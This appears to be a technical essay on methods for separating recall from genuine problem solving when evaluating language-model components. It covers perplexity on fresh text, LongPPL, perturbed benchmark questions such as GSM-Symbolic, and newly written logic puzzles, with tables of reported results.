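MMLU has enough questions to measure small differences precisely. For two models that score about 93 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so a one-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But one point is only about 140 questions, and roughly 900 questions in the test set are faulty. The higher-scoring model may match incorrect answers in the key more often, or may have trained on more of the test questions.

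A low score is still informative, because a model that misses a third of the questions lacks knowledge or skills that the best models have. Developers can also use MMLU to check whether compression or further training has damaged a model, and to compare smaller models trained on the same data, as in the Engram experiments. Even in such comparisons, a model with a better memory might gain more from any leaked questions.

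Removing the answer options can make an old multiple-choice benchmark difficult again. Chandak and colleagues removed them from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept only the questions that still had a single clear answer. Scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model they tested in 2025 reached only about 60 percent.

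## How can evaluators separate recall from problem solving?

Suppose a developer adds a lookup component to a language model and its perplexity falls from 10 to 9. An evaluator can check whether the model has also become better at solving problems by testing it with and without the component in six steps. The first three are easy to run because they need only text and log loss. They can show that the component mostly copies, but only the tasks in the last three can show that the model solves problems better.

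### Step 1: Use text that is new to the system

The evaluator collects text that people wrote after the developer closed the training data and the datastore, removes passages that closely match anything stored, and compares the results with those on older text of the same kind. If the component lowers perplexity only on the older text, its gain came from stored copies. If it helps equally on both, it contains more general information, though this may only be how common phrases end.

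The two sets of text should have similar subjects and styles. For example, Liu and colleagues' ∞-gram helped much less on new Wikipedia articles than on the Pile, but older Wikipedia articles would have made a better comparison than the Pile.

Recently published test text can still contain old wording, because news reports repeat press releases and judges quote earlier judgments. A loose filter leaves these copies in, while a filter that removes every shared phrase leaves text that no longer resembles ordinary writing. Reporting the gain from retrieval at several levels of filter strictness, as Borgeaud and colleagues did for RETRO, is safer. The datastore also has to stay frozen, because a system that keeps adding web pages may have stored the test text before the evaluation.

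### Step 2: Set aside the tokens that a lookup already predicts

A gain on new text can still come entirely from stock phrases. To check, the evaluator sorts the tokens into those that a simple n-gram or retrieval model already predicts and those that it doesn't, then measures the loss on each group. With invented numbers, the fall in perplexity from 10 to 9 might break down like this:

| Tokens | Share of text | Loss without component | Loss with component |
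|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the n-gram model | 50% | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| All others | 50% | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Whole text | 100% | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Here the component improved predictions for tokens that were already fairly easy to predict and made predictions for the others slightly worse. If it had also lowered the loss on those other tokens, it would be doing more than completing familiar sequences.

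It is fairer to group tokens using only the words before each one. The ∞-gram, for example, can identify positions where the preceding words occur in a corpus and always have the same continuation. If evaluators instead grouped the tokens that a kNN-LM's neighbours miss completely, any kNN-LM would show a higher loss on that group, however good it was.

For RETRO, sorting tokens by their overlap with the retrieved text makes more sense, because the network reads the retrieved passages and could use them to predict words they don't contain. Norlund and colleagues found that retrieval gave almost no gain on such words. It helped on balance when one or two tokens matched, and hardly ever made a prediction worse when three or more did. Their group of tokens without overlap also includes the first 64 tokens of every sequence, for which RETRO has not yet retrieved anything. These tokens pull the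 group's average change towards zero, so an evaluator should count them separately.

A matching word isn't proof of copying, so the evaluator could also reword the retrieved passages, keeping their meaning but leaving few phrases in common with the test text. If most of the gain from retrieval survives, the network is using what the passages mean. Norlund and colleagues suggest a similar change during training to discourage copying. A network trained only on close matches might fail the reworded test even if it could learn to pass it.

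### Step 3: Score the tokens that matter

Many tokens that no lookup can predict still have little to do with reasoning. For instance, a new character's surname may be impossible to work out from anything earlier in a novel. The evaluator therefore needs to find the tokens whose prediction depends on the ability being tested.

The choice of which tokens to score can reverse a conclusion. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B to longer inputs with a method called position interpolation, then tested it on arithmetic. With 16,384 tokens of context, the method lowered perplexity from over 100 to 15.38. But perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 a model would score by guessing evenly among the ten digits.

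Arithmetic problems have an answer key, but ordinary text doesn't mark its important tokens. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, devised a measure called LongPPL that finds tokens that depend on distant context. A reference model predicts each token x twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only the most recent part, about 4,096 tokens. The difference gives the benefit of the distant text:

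benefit = ln p(x | whole text) − ln p(x | recent text)

LongPPL selects a token if this benefit is greater than 2 and ln p(x | whole text) is greater than −2. In other words, the distant text must multiply the token's probability by more than 7.4, and the resulting probability must be above 0.135. The higher threshold on probability excludes tokens that remain hard to predict whatever the context. Three invented cases show how the rule works:

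| Probability with recent text | Probability with whole text | Benefit in nats | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.40 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 3.91 | No, still too hard |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | No, already easy |

The evaluator then computes the perplexity of the model under test on the set of selected tokens, K:

LongPPL = exp(−(1/|K|) × Σ ln p(x | whole text)), summed over the tokens x in K

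Fang and colleagues checked the selection rule on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to find a number in a long list of records. There, researchers know which tokens contain the answer. The rule separated those tokens from the rest with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then calculated LongPPL for a range of models on 50 US government reports and compared the results with scores on three long-context benchmarks. For a good measure, the correlation should be close to −1:

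| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity weighted by benefit, without a cut-off | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Replacing the 72-billion-parameter reference model with an 8-billion-parameter one gave similar correlations. Letting each model select its own tokens did not work.

Changes on these tokens barely affect the average because there are so few of them. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), LongPPL selected 1.42 percent of the tokens in 10,000 documents. If a model's loss fell by one nat on each of them, an ordinary perplexity of 10 would fall only to 9.86.

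The measure is also noisy when there are few suitable tokens. Another reproduction, in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), found 3,920 suitable tokens in 50 government reports, and one report had none. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than ten such tokens because their scores sometimes become extremely large. More generally, a few tokens with a very high loss can dominate the mean, so *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) recommends looking at percentiles of the loss as well.

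Training experiments provide some evidence that the selected tokens matter. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books for 200 steps, giving more weight to tokens that distant text made easier to predict. The model scored 46 percent on LongEval and 49.7 on RULER, compared with 24 percent and 42.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. With Mistral-7B, trained on scientific papers, the RULER score hardly changed.

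Ordinary perplexity is sometimes more informative about long texts than Fang and colleagues' correlations suggest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites several studies in which it failed to predict the long-context abilities of different models, but also one in which it tracked them when the models shared the same base. Sharing most of the design may not be enough, though. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of seemingly minor architectural choices, found at most a slight correlation between training loss and long-context ability. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context usually makes over 40 percent of tokens easier to predict, though most of these improvements are presumably too small for LongPPL to count.

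LongPPL measures the use of distant text, which may require no problem solving. If a name appears on page 1 and again on page 40, a model only has to copy it. A component that searches the document for similar passages could therefore achieve an excellent LongPPL through recall. The measure is also a poor fit for short texts. In a comparison of styles of step-by-step reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. An evaluator could adapt LongPPL to study problem solving by deleting the quantities from a problem and selecting the tokens in its solution that become much harder to predict.

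### Where in the sentence does the change occur?

A model can also prefer the right sentence for the wrong reason. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few "pivotal" words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A prompt presents both sentences and labels one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. The model passes if its perplexity is lower when the labels are correct than when they are swapped.

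If the model has noticed the grammar, most of the difference between the two prompts should fall on "herself" and "himself". Prins and colleagues therefore compared the probability p of each token in the two prompts and calculated:

share = Σ |change in 1/p| over the pivotal tokens, divided by the same sum over all tokens

The tests covered four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes. High accuracy did not coincide with a high share of the difference falling on the pivotal words. Those words sometimes accounted for the whole difference on the ambiguity task, but for at most about half of it on the two grammar tasks, under a stricter version of the measure. In the stereotype task, some of the difference fell on the full stops.

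A low share is only weak evidence of a wrong reason. As a control, Prins and colleagues inserted one real word into a list of nonsense words, where the real word should explain everything, and the stricter measure still reached only about 0.6. A wrong word can also legitimately change what is likely to follow it. And using 1/p gives enormous weight to improbable tokens. When a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, it adds 1,000 to the sum, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 adds about 9. In nats, the fall from 0.9 to 0.1 is three times as large. (Prins and colleagues chose 1/p deliberately, to make such spikes stand out.)

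The method is still useful for judging a component of a model. If adding a datastore improves the model's score on a grammar test, the evaluator can check whether the probabilities changed at the word being tested, such as "herself", or at an irrelevant word.

### Step 4: Match the loss and the computation

A component may raise task scores simply by making the system larger or adding training. Evaluators therefore need to compare the system with a baseline that lacks the component but has had the same data and computation, including any computation used to search a datastore. If the baseline scores just as well, ordinary training would have produced the same gain.

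The evaluator can also express a gain as the amount of extra training that would have produced it. By this measure, Magnusson and colleagues' word counts generally helped less with answers to task questions than with general text. This gap suggests that much of the improvement in prediction did not help with the tasks.

Comparing systems at equal loss shows whether a component changes ability in a way that average loss doesn't reflect. Engram outperformed a baseline with equal loss on most long-context tasks, while Llama-2 with a kNN-LM was much worse at arithmetic than models with the same perplexity on Wikipedia. Evaluators should match the loss on text relevant to the task. Because overconfidence also raises the loss, as Veličković and colleagues showed, it helps to first rescale each model's probabilities using separate text.

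Switching off a retrieval or memory component is most informative when the component was added to an already trained network. In a kNN-LM, setting the retrieval weight to zero restores the original model exactly. A network trained with the component, as Engram is with its memory, may depend on it for things the network could otherwise have learned, so a large drop in performance can exaggerate what the component adds.

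A less disruptive test is to leave the component on but give it the wrong content, such as passages retrieved for another question. If the score stays the same, the stored content isn't improving it. The component may still have been useful during training, because training with retrieval can improve the rest of the network, as it apparently did in InstructRetro.

### Step 5: Change the questions

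A model that solved a problem by recalling its answer should fail when the numbers change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. In other versions, they added two further conditions to the problem, or a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. These are the scores of five of their 25 models:

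| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi mistake fits this explanation, since most school problems use every number they give. But a pupil who expects to use every number might make the same mistake, and problems with more conditions are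 harder for anyone.

The fairest comparison uses the versions that change only names and numbers, on which scores drop only slightly. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 originals, so if a model scores 85 percent on the originals, that score has a standard error of 3.6 points. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that lets difficulty vary by original question, and found a significant change in only eight.

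Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. When they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For Phi-2, the drop also disappeared when the model wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that it used the right method but miscalculated. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

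The other 12 models may still have lost some accuracy, because a test based on 100 questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. In the original study, 21 of 25 models did better on the old questions than on the typical new set. But all the models faced the same questions, so larger numbers in the new ones could have lowered many scores at once. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing would add much to their main point.

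The difficulty of the altered questions matters less when judging a component, because the system answers the same questions with and without it. If the component raises a model's score from 60 to 68 on the original questions and from 50 to 58 on the altered ones, the gain carries over, even though the altered questions are harder. If the score on the altered questions rises only to 51, most of the gain depends on the original wording or numbers. The comparison is unreliable when scores are close to zero or 100, and it needs many different original questions, not just many versions of a few.

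A more radical test changes the rules of a familiar task. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, it is 100. A model that knows how addition works in general should be able to do both. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on a range of these "counterfactual" tasks. The models did substantially worse than on the usual versions but mostly better than chance, so they had some general ability as well as habits tied to the familiar rules.

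The same study used simple comprehension checks to test whether the models understood the new rules. For base 9, a model might have to give the number that comes after 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the tasks, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation. However, people who grew up with base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in score doesn't mean a model was only reciting.

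Newer models cope better with superficial changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded 100 GSM8K questions into 4,473 tests with up to five levels of disruption. It tested four models, all from 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled rewording, spelling mistakes and format changes well. But when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the problem, every model's accuracy eventually fell below 80 percent of its normal level. This may be partly because the models followed those instructions. A model that uses the wrong operation when told to could still be able to solve the original problem.

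Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable. The models usually recognised when essential information was missing, but tended to calculate an answer anyway when a question had an impossible premise. Such questions are a useful test for recall, because a model can apply a familiar method and get a number whether or not the problem makes sense.

### Step 6: Write new questions and compute the answers

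Entirely new questions can't have leaked in advance, but someone has to work out the answers, and mistakes become more likely as the questions get harder. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese logic benchmark from researchers at Fudan University and Tencent, uses programs to compute the answers. Undergraduates wrote 228 short puzzles, and AI agents made them harder without solving them, producing a Base set of 195 longer items with 922 sub-questions. Two agents then independently translated each item into code, from which logic solvers derived the answers. A human expert reviewed the translations, and the researchers kept only items on which both versions agreed.

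They also made a Hard set of 100 items with far more possible cases. Seven models from mid-2026 scored as follows:

| Model | Original puzzles | Base, per sub-question | Base, whole item | Hard | Hard, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 13.7 | 40.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 74.2 | 15.6 | 55.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 57.9 | 4.0 | 41.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0 | 82.9 | 52.5 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
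| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9 | 81.2 | 51.8 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 3.0 | 20.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8 | 73.2 | 44.6 | 5.0 | 26.0 |

The models scored within 6 points of each other on the original puzzles, but their scores spanned 33 points on whole Base items. Scores fell partly because a Base item counts as correct only if every sub-question is right, and items average 4.7 sub-questions. When sub-questions were scored individually, the two best models did slightly better than on the original puzzles. GLM-5.3 still scored 20 points lower, though in 99 of its 585 attempts it reached its length limit without giving a usable answer.

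The fall mainly reflects how well the models kept track of many possibilities. For every model, at least half the errors on the Base set came from listing too few or too many cases, while misread rules accounted for 12 to 26 percent. The undergraduates' puzzles were new as well, so the fall doesn't measure how much the models relied on memory. A datastore can't contain the list of cases for a puzzle that nobody had written yet, so a lookup component could improve scores here only by supplying a method or by leaving the network more capacity for the work.

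The answer key may be biased toward GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the top two scorers on the Base set, because they also powered the agents that translated the items into code. If both misread a rule in the same way, the key would contain their mistake and their wrong answers would be marked correct. The expert looked for shared misreadings, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

An evaluator who uses new questions to judge a component should give the system the same tools whether or not the component is present. On the Hard set, letting models write and run code raised their scores by 17 to 40 points, which could hide the effect of a component. The questions also have to match the model's ability. Many of the networks in which researchers try out new components would score close to zero on HyperLogic, so their scores couldn't show whether a component helped. Easier puzzles, written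 and checked in the same way, would be more informative.

### Solving problems takes memory too

Even a completely new question draws on what a model has learned. To answer the MMLU question about rolls of a die, a model has to recall what add-one smoothing is before applying it to the numbers.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed from one question to the next. For mathematical problems, the most influential documents hardly ever contained the answer. They often showed how to solve such problems, for example with a formula or code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers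 to many problems of the same type.

The estimates are approximate, and five million documents are a small part of the models' training data, so an answer could have appeared elsewhere in that data. Still, the results suggest that these models solved problems partly by remembering methods, much as people do. Recall and problem solving are therefore better seen as the ends of a scale. At the recall end, a model repeats a stored answer. Further along, it follows a worked example with different numbers, and beyond that, it applies a general method to an unfamiliar situation. At the other end, it combines methods it has never encountered together.

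A component that stores methods could help at any of these points except perhaps the last, and an evaluator can estimate how far along the scale its benefits extend by making the questions less and less like the stored material. Taken together, the six steps can produce these patterns:

| Result of adding the component | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Perplexity falls on old text but not on comparable new text | The gain comes from stored copies |
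| Perplexity falls on new text, but only for tokens that an n-gram model predicts | The component improves surface statistics |
| Loss also falls on tokens that depend on distant text | The system uses its context better, possibly by copying from it |
| Task scores rise, but a rival with equal data and computation does as well | Ordinary training would have brought the same gain |
| Scores rise on published questions but not on altered or new ones | The system recalls the published questions or close relatives of them |
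| Scores rise by similar amounts on published, altered and new questions | The component helps the system solve problems of that kind |
| Scores on new questions rise while loss stays the same | The component improves problem solving in a way that average loss doesn't reflect |
| Perplexity falls everywhere, but scores on new questions don't rise | There is no evidence of better problem solving, though a small test could miss a small gain |
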